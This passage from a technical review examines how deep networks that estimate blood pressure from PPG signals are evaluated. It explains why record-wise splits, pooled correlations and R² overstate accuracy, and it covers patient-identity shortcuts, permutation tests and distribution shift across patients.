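|---|---|---|---|
| XResNet1d50 with uncertainty | 63% | 36% | 32% |
| PPNet | 59% | 29% | 28% |
| XResNet1d101 | 56% | 23% | 30% |
| LeNet1d | 37% | −10% | 32% |

In the first column, every network except LeNet1d looks about twice as good on familiar patients as on new ones. Most of that advantage disappears in the second column. The best network's SDE is 11.4 mmHg on familiar patients and 15.6 mmHg on new ones, but in both tests it removes about a third of the appropriate baseline's error variance. LeNet1d does as well as the best network on new patients, but on familiar patients it does worse than predicting each patient's own median.

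The contrast is sharper for DBP. On familiar patients, the best network's error variance is 62% lower than the global baseline's but only 10% lower than the per-patient baseline's. On new patients, it is 31% lower than the global baseline's. The network's MAE is almost 3 mmHg lower on familiar patients than on new ones, and most of that difference comes from knowing each patient's usual level.

A network may be doing different things in the two tests even though the percentages are similar. On familiar patients, 36% is a share of the changes within patients. Some of it may come from matching test segments to training segments recorded moments earlier or later, which would not help with a recording made the next day. On new patients, 32% is a share of all the variation, including differences between people. A network could reach that figure by inferring from pulse shape who tends to have high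 blood pressure, without tracking anyone's changes over time.

This also explains why the gap in error between the two tests is slightly smaller for the networks than for the baselines. XResNet1d101's SBP error was 3.4 mmHg higher on new patients, compared with 4.2 mmHg for the baselines. The network can partly infer a new patient's usual level from the signal, so having seen the patient before reduces its error less.

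### Why the difference varies between datasets

With normal errors and equally variable patients, the ratio of the two baselines depends only on the patient share of the variance:

$$\frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{per-patient}}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{global}}} = \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

In PulseDB, where the share is 62%, knowing a patient's usual level lowers the expected error by 38%. In VitalDB, where the share is 43%, the reduction is 24%. VitalDB's patients were in surgery, where anaesthetics and blood loss can change blood pressure a lot within an hour, so a patient's average predicts individual readings less well.

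The share can be much lower. In *A prototype photoplethysmography-based cuffless device shows promising results*, with 22 readings from each of 38 people, the intraclass correlation of the reference SBP was only 0.2. In data like these, a per-patient baseline would lower the expected error by 11%. The same network could therefore show a large difference between the two tests on one dataset and a small one on another, even if it handled new patients equally well on both.

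### Patient level without any data from the patient

Age, sex and weight also help predict a person's usual blood pressure, so a model can estimate that level better even in a calibration-free test. Kaetheeswaran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Free Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using Multimodal ECG-PPG Fusion*, tested this with a Google Pixel Watch. They took five cuff readings from each of 40 people aged 19 to 75, who sat, stood and walked during the session. Their network used 8 seconds of ECG and PPG, along with the person's age, sex, race, height, weight and body mass index class. They tested it with leave-one-subject-out evaluation.

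The network's SBP error was 9.13 mmHg, 40% lower than the global baseline's 15.14 mmHg. On VitalDB, the reduction was 17%. Kaetheeswaran and colleagues take the 40% reduction as a sign that the network captured individual variation in blood pressure.

The standard deviations of the errors suggest that the network improved on the global baseline only in estimating each patient's usual level. The standard deviation was 5.60 mmHg for the network and 5.48 mmHg for the baseline. SBP had a standard deviation of 18.2 mmHg across the whole dataset, so the baseline's nearly constant estimate could not have produced a figure of 5.48 if all the errors were pooled. The figure makes sense only if the team calculated the standard deviation for each person and then averaged the results. In that case, the network's errors varied within a person about as much as the baseline's, and the results give no sign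 that the network followed the rises and falls between sitting, standing and walking.

Much of the information about each patient's usual level seems to have come from the personal details. Without them, the SBP error rose to 12.99 mmHg. Kaetheeswaran and colleagues report that the full network met the AAMI limits for mean error and standard deviation. The global baseline would meet them too, with a mean error of 0.67 mmHg and a standard deviation of 5.48 mmHg when calculated the same way.

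### Pooled and within-patient correlation

Many papers report a correlation between the estimates and the reference values across all segments from all patients. This pooled correlation reflects both how well a model tells high-pressure patients from low-pressure ones and how well it follows the changes within each patient. A per-patient baseline does only the first and uses no signal, yet its pooled correlation is $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 0.79 for SBP on PulseDB and 0.65 on VitalDB. *Photoplethysmography-Based Blood Pressure Monitoring Could Improve Patient Outcome during Anesthesia Induction* cites a warning from Mukkamala and colleagues that, for calibrated cuffless devices, the correlation across a cohort may be high simply because people's pressures differ so much.

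The coefficient of determination has the same weakness:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_{ij} - \hat{y}_{ij})^2}{\sum (y_{ij} - \bar{y})^2}$$

The denominator of $R^2$ is the squared error from predicting the overall average $\bar{y}$ for everyone, so $R^2$ always compares a model with a global baseline. A per-patient baseline has an $R^2$ of about 0.62 for SBP on PulseDB.

A small example shows how misleading the pooled figure can be. Suppose a network produces these estimates for two patients, in mmHg:

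| Patient | Reference | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 107 |
| A | 110 | 103 |
| B | 150 | 157 |
| B | 160 | 153 |

The pooled correlation is 0.96, but the correlation within each patient is −1 because each patient's estimate falls when the pressure rises. A doctor who used this network to check whether a drug had lowered a patient's blood pressure would see the estimate rise if the drug had worked.

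Subtracting each patient's own averages first removes the differences between patients:

$$r_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum (y_{ij} - \bar{y}_i)(\hat{y}_{ij} - \bar{\hat{y}}_i)}{\sqrt{\sum (y_{ij} - \bar{y}_i)^2 \sum (\hat{y}_{ij} - \bar{\hat{y}}_i)^2}}$$

*Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes an equivalent method, which fits a line for each person with a shared slope and a separate intercept. This method gives no credit to a per-patient baseline, because the baseline's estimates don't vary within a patient and the correlation is therefore undefined.

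Correlations within people and between people can also differ in real physiological data. *End-tidal CO2 responses and ventilatory correlates during voluntary hyperventilation* covers 2,298 observations of the carbon dioxide level at the end of a breath, from 30 people. The correlation between this level and the time spent breathing out was 0.62 within people and 0.27 between them. The level's correlation with the total carbon dioxide exhaled was slightly negative within people and positive between them, but both estimates were uncertain.

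Knowing each patient's usual level could also explain some of the results in the older blood pressure studies. For Aguirre's network, Wang and colleagues estimate an SBP correlation of 0.62 with the record-wise split and 0.44 with the subject-wise one. If these are pooled correlations, knowing each patient's usual level could produce the 0.62 by itself if differences between patients made up at least 38% of the variance, a smaller share than in VitalDB. Yan's 0.97 is harder to explain this way, because differences between patients would have to make up about 94% of the variance. Either the pressure of Yan's patients barely changed during their recordings, or the network also picked up something about individual segments. A within-patient correlation would help to distinguish these explanations.

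A high within-patient correlation would not show that the estimates are accurate. A network whose output rises by 1 mmHg for every 10 mmHg rise in true pressure has a perfect within-patient correlation, but it would miss most of a dangerous rise.

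## What does a network learn about patients in its training data?

A network that trains on many segments from one patient can learn to recognise that patient's signal and link it with the patient's usual blood pressure. This helps only on other segments from the same patient. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on PulseDB, its error on new patients began to rise within the first 20 passes through the training data, while its error on patients in its training data kept falling.

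### From signal to person to label

In this shortcut, the network learns features that differ between people but stay much the same within one person, such as the typical shape of someone's pulse, and learns which labels go with each person. Training produces this behaviour because recognising the patient lowers the error on the training segments. A record-wise test does not distinguish it from reading blood pressure from the pulse, because a label that fits a patient's training segments usually fits the same patient's test segments too.

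Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give an example with four people and one measurement, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. An algorithm that treats slow walking as a sign of the disease misclassifies the slower healthy person and the faster patient, so its accuracy in a subject-wise test is about 50%.

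Now suppose that each person supplies ten recordings and the test holds out one of them. The training set still has that person's other nine, made at the same speed. The algorithm can reach 100% accuracy by learning that 0.4 metres per second means healthy and 0.6 means Parkinson's, which is true of these four people but useless for classifying a fifth.

In this example, a patient's identity fully determines the label because the diagnosis does not change between recordings. Blood pressure does change, so a network that only recognises the patient performs only about as well as the per-patient baseline. To do better, it has to track the changes or match the input to a training segment from nearly the same moment.

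### A simulation in which the true error is known

With real patients, nobody knows a model's exact error in the whole population. Saeb and colleagues therefore simulated people whose measurements they could generate without limit. Feature $k$ in record $j$ from person $i$ has the value

$$x_{ijk} = 0.5\,D_i + b\,T_{ik} + c\,V_{ijk} + 0.1\,E_k$$

Here $D_i$ is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, so the disease shifts each feature by 1. $T$ is a random trait that stays fixed for each person, $V$ is random variation between one person's records, and $E$ is a random term shared by everyone. Saeb and colleagues varied $b$ and $c$ from 0 to 2. At $b = 2$, the standard deviation of people's fixed traits is twice the shift from the disease.

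They simulated between 4 and 32 people with 100 records each and trained random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) to tell patients from healthy people. They then tested the same forests on ten new simulated people to find the true error.

When there were few people, increasing the fixed differences between them greatly raised the subject-wise error but barely changed the record-wise error. The subject-wise error was close to the true error, while the record-wise error was far too low. This gap did not disappear as the number of people grew, but it shrank, because it is harder for a forest to recognise one person among 32 than among four.

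Saeb and colleagues found a similar pattern in real phone sensor data from 30 people who sat, stood, lay down, walked and went up and down stairs. With a record-wise split, the random forest misclassified about 2% of the records, regardless of how many people were included. With a subject-wise split, the forest's error was 27% when it was trained on one person and tested on another, and about 7% when they used all 30 people and 30 folds.

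Unlike in the Parkinson's example, knowing who someone is does not reveal the label here, because all 30 people did all six activities. The record-wise forest had an advantage because it had trained on examples of how each test person walks or climbs stairs, including some recorded just before or after the test record. A network could gain the same advantage in blood pressure estimation by learning how a particular patient's pulse changes when their pressure rises.

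Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 used a record-wise split. In the 47 papers that gave usable figures, the median error was 5.6% with record-wise splits and 13% with subject-wise ones. The papers studied different conditions, so the split may not account for all of that difference.

### One training run, two tests

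The simulation had at most 32 people and ten features, whereas PulseDB has about 2,500 training patients. Recognising one patient among that many is harder, but a deep network can learn much finer distinctions than a small forest.

Wang and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and measured its errors on both test sets throughout. On the training data, the mean error reached zero within a few epochs, while the standard deviation of the error started near the standard deviation of blood pressure and then fell slowly. So the network first learned to predict the average blood pressure for everyone, and only then began to predict the differences between segments.

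The squared error and the standard deviation of the error fell throughout training on the calibration-based test. On the calibration-free test, both fell at first but started to rise within 20 epochs. The networks for SBP and DBP showed nearly the same pattern.

What the network learned after the first 20 epochs carried over to new segments only if they came from patients in the training data. This differs from the usual form of overfitting, in which a network memorises individual training examples and gets worse on all others. Memorising single segments should have raised the error on both test sets, because neither contained any training segments.

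The figure of 20 epochs is specific to this experiment. Wang and colleagues used a very low learning rate of $10^{-6}$, so each step changed the network only slightly, and they trained both networks from a single starting point. With a higher learning rate, the error on new patients could start to rise much sooner.

### Larger networks gain mainly on familiar patients

If recognising patients takes capacity, small networks should gain less from having trained on the patients they are tested on. The benchmark by Moulaeifard and colleagues, who trained a separate network for each test, allows a rough check. The table gives the SBP error in mmHg for four networks, first on the calibration-based test and then on the calibration-free test.

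| Network | VitalDB and MIMIC combined | VitalDB only | MIMIC only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1D | 14.66 / 13.88 | 11.61 / 12.37 | 14.37 / 15.41 |
| XResNet1d50 | 9.96 / 14.12 | 9.49 / 12.40 | 10.14 / 15.36 |
| XResNet1d101 | 9.43 / 13.97 | 9.09 / 12.70 | 9.52 / 15.47 |
| Inception1D | 10.37 / 13.71 | 9.65 / 14.54 | 10.52 / 17.46 |

LeNet1D is shallow, and the other three networks are deep. On the combined data, all four have nearly the same error on new patients, between 13.71 and 14.12 mmHg. On patients already in the training data, the deep networks' errors are 4 to 5 mmHg lower than LeNet1D's, so their extra capacity helped substantially only with patients they had seen before. Moulaeifard and colleagues likewise suggest that the calibration-based test favours networks with the capacity to memorise specific patients.

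In the combined data, LeNet1D's error was slightly higher for patients it had trained on than for new patients. This probably reflects chance differences between two training runs, since training on a patient's data is unlikely to make predictions for that patient worse. On VitalDB and MIMIC separately, its error was about 1 mmHg lower for patients it had trained on, compared with 3 to 7 mmHg lower for the deep networks.

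The networks differ in design as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. XResNet1d50 and XResNet1d101 are the closest pair, as they belong to the same family and differ mainly in depth. On the combined data, the deeper network's error was 0.53 mmHg lower for patients in its training data and 0.15 mmHg lower for new patients.

### Training on a patient is not enough

A network can also train on a patient without learning much that is specific to that patient. Moulaeifard and colleagues trained XResNet1d101 in three ways on the combined data. They kept the version that scored best on a validation set, using different validation patients each time.

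| Patients in the calibration-based test who were also in the training data | Patients used to choose the version | SBP error, calibration-based test | SBP error, calibration-free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | The same patients | 9.43 | 15.53 |
| About 89% | 186 new patients | 13.87 | 13.97 |
| All | 149 new patients | 13.61 | 13.96 |

The second row is the network from the reverse test described earlier, which did no better on mostly familiar patients than on new ones. The third row is stronger evidence of the same point. This network had trained on every patient in the calibration-based test, with about 11% more segments than the network in the first row, but its error on these patients was more than 4 mmHg higher than that network's.

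Wang and colleagues' training curves fit the earlier explanation that the choice of network version matters. The version that does best on new patients probably comes early in training, when the network has learned little about individual patients, while the one that does best on patients in the training data probably comes late.

### Recognising a patient or copying a neighbour

So far, "patient-specific knowledge" has meant two things. A network may recognise a patient from lasting features, such as the stiffness of the arteries, which would still help the next day. It may also match a test segment to a training segment recorded moments earlier, when the heart rate, sensor position and blood pressure were almost the same. Potail and colleagues call the first subject leakage and the second temporal leakage. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (2019) makes the same distinction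 for movement data, where samples from one person resemble each other, especially if they come from the same session.

Three kinds of split make it possible to separate the two.

| Split | Is the test patient in the training data? | Are neighbouring segments in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by segment | Yes | Yes |
| By time, with a gap between training and test | Yes | No |
| Subject-wise | No | No |

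The split by time isolates the benefit of knowing the patient, but no split can isolate the effect of copying from neighbouring segments, because those segments always come from the same patient as the test segment. A researcher can estimate the effect of copying by comparing the error of the random split with that of the split by time, though the comparison is imperfect because the patient may also have changed by the time of the test.

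The necessary time gap between training and test data depends on how quickly the signal and the label change. *Take it Personally* (2026), a study of emotion detection from PPG, splits each person's data by whole days because a random split can put windows from the same minute in both the training and test sets.

Ramesh, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Feasibility of PPG-Based Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Level Estimation*, used all three kinds of split on VitalDB. They rebuilt five published methods that estimate blood glucose from a PPG. They assigned each laboratory glucose value to every window in the 16 minutes of PPG around the test. In a random split, windows from the same 16 minutes could be in both the training and test sets with the same label.

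The split by time used 76 patients who had more than one recording. One recording from each test patient went into the training set and another into the test set. The table gives the results for a ResNet-34, the method with the best score on the random split.

| Split | $R^2$ | MAE (mg/dL) | MAE of the global baseline (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, by window | 0.60 | 13.97 | 26.40 |
| Same patient, different recording | −0.08 | 36.18 | 30.61 |
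| New patients | −0.04 | 25.93 | 26.39 |

The network looked useful only when it had trained on windows from the recording it was tested on. Training on another recording from the same patient did not help. A much lighter network had an $R^2$ of 0.00 even with the random split, so it apparently could not exploit the leak, much like LeNet1D on PulseDB.

The result in the middle row is uncertain because the study had only 76 patients, and $R^2$ varied between folds with a standard deviation of 0.22. Glucose may also differ a lot between two recordings of the same patient, so recognising the patient would barely help predict the label. Blood pressure is more stable within one hospital recording, so recognising the patient should help more.

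There is some evidence that networks learn lasting traits of a patient, beyond what they gain from copying neighbouring segments. In *Assessment of Non-Invasive Blood Pressure Prediction from PPG and rPPG Signals*, Schrumpf, Frenzel and colleagues (2021) retrained blood pressure networks on either the first 20% of each test patient's recording or a random 20%. The random 20% scatters training segments among the test segments, while the first 20% leaves most test segments far from any training data. Personalising the networks reduced errors significantly, and the choice of technique mattered less. If the benefit had come mainly from copying neighbours, the random 20% should have reduced errors much more than the first 20%.

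Yi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized and Explainable Blood Pressure Estimation from PPG via Hybrid CNN–Morphological Features*, trained a separate model for each patient. They divided each recording into blocks in time order, with buffers between training and test data. The SBP error was 3.77 mmHg when the network received ten hand-designed features of the pulse shape along with the signal, and 6.70 mmHg with the signal alone. Because of the buffers, copying immediate neighbours cannot explain the low error. Stable blood pressure within a patient could explain part of it, so the error should be compared with the per-patient baseline.

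PulseDB's calibration-based test draws its segments at random from the same patients' recordings as the training segments, so a test segment can fall close in time to a training segment. The test therefore cannot distinguish a network that recognizes the patient from one that copies the blood pressure of a nearby training segment. The difference in error between the calibration-based and calibration-free tests is an upper limit on how much training on a patient's data would reduce the error for that patient on another day.

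In activity recognition, researchers often make the problem worse by cutting recordings into overlapping windows before a random split. *Too Good To Be True* (2023) reports that performance fell by 5.4% to 33.6% when the evaluation removed this bias.

### Can networks really tell people apart?

Researchers can test for the first step of the shortcut by training a model to identify the person. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* reports that classifiers identified every child correctly from movement recordings, the same data that other classifiers were supposed to use to detect autism. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* reports that a model trained only to recognise people in an EEG dataset separated depressed from healthy participants perfectly once the researchers looked up the diagnosis of each person it identified.

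An ECG can also identify people. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Rahmani, 2025) re-identified people in public datasets with 85% accuracy, using data from 109 participants and assuming an attacker with only partial knowledge. The method misclassified 15.6% of unknown people as known and failed to recognise 12.8% of known people.

PulseDB has over 20 times as many training patients, but estimating blood pressure is easier than identifying patients, because confusing two patients with similar blood pressures adds little error. For the PPG, the evidence from PulseDB is indirect. The deep networks' advantage on familiar patients came from a PPG alone, and some of that advantage may come from copying neighbours.

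### A permutation test for identity

Being able to recognise people does not prove that a diagnostic model relies on it. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, measure this by giving people false diagnoses. The test has four steps:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, so that all of one person's records get the same new label.
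2. Divide the records at random into a training set and a test set.
3. Train the classifier on the shuffled labels and measure its performance on the test set.
4. Repeat many times to obtain a distribution of scores.

The shuffled labels are unrelated to the disease, so a classifier that relies on signs of disease will perform at chance. One that recognises individual people will still do well, because each person has the same shuffled label in the training and test sets.

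Chaibub Neto and colleagues measured performance with the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random record from a patient than to a random record from a healthy person. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The voice recordings came from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease, and covered 11 people selected with the disease and 11 without, each with at least 100 recordings. When the diagnoses were shuffled, the AUCs centred on 0.95, and the AUC with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of that distribution. The classifier was mostly recognising the 22 voices, although the real result alone would have suggested an excellent test for Parkinson's.

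A second task, in which people tapped on the screen, gave a different result. The AUC with shuffled labels was again well above 0.5, but with the real labels it was higher than most of the shuffled results, so the classifier had learned something about the disease as well as about the people. In both tasks, the shuffled scores fell when the team included more people, as in the simulation by Saeb and colleagues.

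The proportion of shuffled runs that do at least as well as the real one gives a p-value for whether the classifier has learned anything about the disease:

$$p = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\mathbf{1}\{m_i^* \geq m_o\}$$

Here $P$ is the number of shuffles, $m_i^*$ is the score in shuffle $i$ and $m_o$ is the score with the real labels. A small $p$ means that recognising people is unlikely to explain the whole score.

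An earlier preprint, *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017), describes a formal test of whether a classifier has learned participants' identities. The test compares the median score from the shuffled-label runs with the medians obtained after also shuffling the signal features between records, which breaks their link with the person. It requires a lot of computation because every shuffle of the features needs its own full set of label shuffles. Using 100 of each would require training 10,000 classifiers.

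If the split is random, the test cannot distinguish recognising a person from copying a neighbouring record, because neighbouring records share the false label. The test also assumes that each person has one fixed label, but Chaibub Neto and colleagues write that researchers could adapt it to numerical quantities. For blood pressure, one way would be to exchange patients' average levels while keeping each patient's changes around the average. A network that still predicted the exchanged levels would be relying on who the patient is or on neighbouring segments.

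### Can a subject-wise split also mislead?

Max Little, who reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, argued that it can. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains his objection, a second reviewer's comments and the reply from Saeb's team.

Standard cross-validation assumes that the training and test records come from the same distribution. If each person's records form a separate cluster, a random, record-wise split puts records from every cluster in both sets, so the two distributions match. A subject-wise split removes whole clusters from training, and the model may then fail because its training data included no one like the test person. Little argues that the subject-wise error could then be too high, and that the record-wise error need not be too low.

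His evidence came from voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease. The feature he examined had a different distribution for each person, but successive recordings from the same person had an average correlation of only 0.06. He concluded that the records were effectively independent, which weakens one of the main reasons for keeping each person's records together.

The disagreement is largely about which error the test should estimate. If future recordings will come from people already in the dataset, a random split matches the training and test distributions. A diagnostic model will be used on new people, who form new clusters. Gaël Varoquaux, the second reviewer, writes that the error should then be an average over people, which requires all of a person's data to be in either the training set or the test set. Saeb and colleagues reply that if a study recruits people at random,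 someone left out of training fairly represents a future patient. They add that a record-wise split on a small dataset could make it appear possible to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

A model can also use the shortcut when successive recordings have low correlation. The walkers in the example had constant speeds, so there was nothing to correlate over time, but a record-wise test still gave 100% accuracy. In simulations, Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that models can exploit identity even when one person's measurements are independent of each other.

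Little correctly argues that a small training set can raise the subject-wise error. In the activity data, the error was 27% after training on one person and fell to 7% with more people. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also found signs of this effect in mPower. But a small training set cannot explain an AUC of 0.95 with false diagnoses, which shows that the record-wise score was itself misleading. The problem should be smaller in PulseDB, where holding out 279 patients still leaves 2,506 for training.

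His other main point still stands. A subject-wise split reveals that a model depends on identity, but it does not remove every misleading pattern. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of disease and still do well on new people from the same dataset. A blood pressure network could similarly lower its error on a calibration-free test by inferring a new patient's age from the pulse and predicting the typical pressure for that age.

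Little's recommendation is to fix the source of the problem in the model or the data. For blood pressure, Wang and colleagues suggest domain adversarial training, which penalises a network if its internal features reveal which patient a signal came from. Only a test on new patients can show whether this improves the estimates for them.

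## Why does a model that works on some patients fail on others?

Two people with the same PPG waveform can have different blood pressures, because the waveform also depends on the arteries, the skin and the sensor. A network trained on thousands of patients learns the average relation between waveform and pressure, and a new patient may be far from that average. Errors are usually larger when the new patients come from another dataset. In external tests of networks trained on PulseDB, the SBP error ranged from about 10 mmHg to almost 45 mmHg.

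### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write $x$ for a segment of signal and $y$ for the blood pressure that goes with it. The training data follow a joint distribution $p_{\text{train}}(x,y)$ and the test data follow $p_{\text{test}}(x,y)$. Distribution shift means that these two differ. Each of them factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

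| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal shift (covariate shift) | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | The test patients have faster heart rates than the training patients |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | Few training patients have high blood pressure, but most test patients do |
| Relation shift (concept shift) | $p(y \mid x)$ and $p(x \mid y)$ | Possibly $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ | The same pulse shape goes with 120 mmHg in one group and 145 mmHg in another |

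In a signal shift, the correct answer for a given pulse stays the same, but the network has trained on few pulses like those in the test. Noise is a common cause. In *Examining the challenges of blood pressure estimation via photoplethysmogram*, Mehta and colleagues kept only windows with regular, repeating pulses and gradually tightened this rule. Their network's performance improved by 29.7% while the dataset shrank by 63%.

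Label shift causes errors because a network trained to minimise squared error skews its estimates towards values common in the training data when a pulse is ambiguous. Suppose a pulse fits 120 and 160 mmHg equally well. If 120 is four times as common as 160 in the training data, the network's best estimate is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 160 = 128 mmHg. In a clinic where the two values are equally common, the best estimate is 140 mmHg, so the network's estimates for such pulses would be 12 mmHg too low on average.

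The spread of the labels also affects the error. When Mehta and colleagues narrowed the range of SBP from 65–200 mmHg to 75–150 mmHg, the standard deviation of their network's error fell from 15.8 to 12.4 mmHg. The narrower range excludes everyone with an SBP above 150 mmHg, including many of the people who most need monitoring.

A relation shift, where the same pulse corresponds to a different blood pressure in the new patients, is the hardest to correct. Knowing how common each pressure is among those patients doesn't help.

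The test patients in PulseDB's calibration-free test are a random tenth of the same pool as the training patients, so there is almost no shift between groups. The shift is between individuals, because each patient $i$ has their own relation $p_i(y \mid x)$ and the network has learned an average over the training patients.

### Same pulse timing, different pressures

Pulse timing shows why the relation differs between people. The Moens–Korteweg equation, which Potail and colleagues use to explain timing methods, treats an artery as an elastic tube. It gives the speed of the pulse wave as

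$$\text{PWV} = \sqrt{\frac{Eh}{2r\rho}}$$

where $E$ is the stiffness of the artery wall, $h$ its thickness, $r$ the radius of the artery and $\rho$ the density of the blood. Blood pressure does not appear in the equation. It enters through $E$, because an artery wall gets stiffer as pressure stretches it. A common approximation is $E = E_0 e^{\alpha P}$, where $P$ is the pressure, $E_0$ is the wall's stiffness at zero pressure and $\alpha$ is about 0.017 per mmHg.

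If the wave travels a distance $D$ in time $T$, its speed is $D/T$. Solving for the pressure gives

$$P = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(\frac{2r\rho D^2}{h E_0 T^2}\right)$$

A sensor measures only $T$. $r$, $h$, $D$ and $E_0$ depend on the person. The table shows three people whose pulses each take exactly 100 milliseconds to arrive.

| Person | Difference from person A | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A | – | 140 mmHg |
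| B | Artery wall 50% stiffer ($E_0$) | 116 mmHg |
| C | Path 10% longer ($D$) | 151 mmHg |

Person B's stiffer arteries carry the wave just as fast at a lower pressure. Person C's wave has a longer path to cover, so it needs a higher pressure to arrive in the same time. A device that measures only the timing must give all three people the same pressure estimate.

If a device times the pulse from the ECG's R-peak, shortening the delay before the aortic valve opens by 10 milliseconds would raise its blood pressure estimate by about 12 mmHg, even if the actual pressure stayed the same.

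A network that uses only the PPG has no travel time as input, but the shape of the pulse depends on many of the same properties. According to Potail and colleagues, the pulse at any point is the sum of a forward wave from the heart and a wave reflected from the small vessels. Wave speed and path length determine how the two overlap, so arterial stiffness and body size change the pulse's shape as well as its timing.

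Several other influences can change the PPG without changing the pressure:

- **Vascular tone.** Muscle in the artery walls tightens or relaxes in response to cold, stress and drugs, which changes both the stiffness of the arteries and the amount of blood that reaches the skin.
- **Age.** Arteries stiffen over the years, so the same pulse shape can go with different pressures at 30 and at 70.
- **Sensor contact.** Pressing the sensor harder against the skin changes the steady part of the signal, and with it the apparent height of the pulses.
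- **Sensor site.** The forward and reflected waves overlap differently along the arm, so one heartbeat gives differently shaped pulses at different places. The small notch that marks the closing of the aortic valve is often missing at the wrist. PulseDB contains only fingertip recordings.

Arterial stiffness and path length barely change during a hospital recording, so a network trained on a patient's data can learn their combined effect without measuring either one. Vascular tone can change within minutes, so it limits accuracy on patients seen in training too.

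*Accuracy of non-invasive cuffless blood pressure in the intensive care unit* fits this account. It found that a general model based on pulse timing, measured at the chest, was inaccurate and missed clinically important events. Models fitted to each patient did significantly better, but they were also more complex and used more of the ECG and PPG, so the improvement did not come from individual fitting alone.

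### Which errors could more data remove?

Suppose a network gives the estimate $\hat{y}(x)$ for a signal $x$. Write $m(x)$ for the average pressure of everyone who could produce that signal, and $m_i(x)$ for the average pressure of patient $i$ when producing it. The expected squared error on new patients is then

$$E\big[(y-\hat{y}(x))^2 \mid x\big] = \big(\hat{y}(x)-m(x)\big)^2 + \text{Var}\big(m_i(x) \mid x\big) + E\big[\text{Var}(y \mid x, i) \mid x\big]$$

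The first term is the network's failure to learn the average relation. More training patients or a better network can reduce it.

The second term comes from differences between people with the same signal. If persons A and B are equally common, the best estimate for a travel time of 100 milliseconds is 128 mmHg, which is wrong by 12 mmHg for both. Training on a million other people would not reduce this error, but information about the patient would, such as their age or a few cuff readings. Developers also fine-tune networks on a patient's readings, as in *End-to-end Automated Deep Neural Network Optimization for PPG-based Blood Pressure Estimation* (2026).

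The third term is the error that remains when the patient is known. It includes sensor noise and changes in vascular tone, and only a better or additional signal can reduce it.

Researchers call the part of a model's uncertainty that can be reduced epistemic and the rest aleatoric. Moulaeifard and Bench estimated both with an ensemble of five networks, trained on the same VitalDB patients from different random starting points. Each network produced an estimate and a variance for every segment. They measured epistemic uncertainty by how much the five estimates disagreed, and aleatoric uncertainty by averaging the five variances.

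On new VitalDB patients, the disagreement had a standard deviation of 3.96 mmHg for SBP, and the ensemble's MAE was 12.33 mmHg. If the errors are roughly normal, that MAE corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15.5 mmHg, so the disagreement accounts for about 7% of the squared error. On the external PPGBP dataset, the disagreement was 10.69 mmHg and the MAE was 16.83 mmHg, so under the same assumption the disagreement accounts for about a quarter of the squared error.

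These shares are probably too low, because the five networks trained on the same patients and can agree on a wrong answer. Still, the small disagreement on VitalDB suggests that retraining the same kind of network on the same kind of data would not remove most of the error there.

### Nearly identical pulses with different pressures

No network can estimate blood pressure accurately from a PPG that contains too little information about it. Mehta and colleagues retrained PPG2ABP, the network whose published test used overlapping windows. The standard deviation of its SBP error was 8.01 mmHg with the original split, 16.2 mmHg when they divided whole recordings at random, and 23.1 mmHg when they kept patients separate. To find out whether better models could lower that last figure, they developed two tools that test whether the PPG contains enough information before anyone trains a model.

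The first tool searches for multi-valued mappings, which are pairs of windows with nearly the same PPG but different pressures. Mehta and colleagues cut the recordings into 2-second windows, aligned each pair and measured the distance between their curves. They counted a pair if the curves were almost identical and SBP differed by more than 8 mmHg. They ran the same search for heart rate, with a threshold of 8 beats per minute. The table shows the share of windows with at least one such match.

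| | MIMIC, same patient | MIMIC, another patient | Aurora-BP, same patient | Aurora-BP, another patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBP | 33.2% | 15.0% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| Heart rate | 0.75% | 2.10% | 0.02% | 0.89% |

Aurora-BP is a dataset of people wearing sensors in a laboratory and in daily life, so the problem also occurs outside intensive care.

Each match limits how accurate a model can be. If two identical windows have pressures of 110 and 130 mmHg, a model has to give them the same estimate, so its average error on the pair is at least 10 mmHg. A model could in principle distinguish nearly identical windows, but its estimates would have to depend so strongly on tiny differences that ordinary sensor noise would cause large errors.

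The matches within one patient are more surprising because differences between people cannot explain them. They therefore belong to the third term of the equation above. A third of the MIMIC windows had such a match, so a short piece of PPG does not determine blood pressure even when the patient is known.

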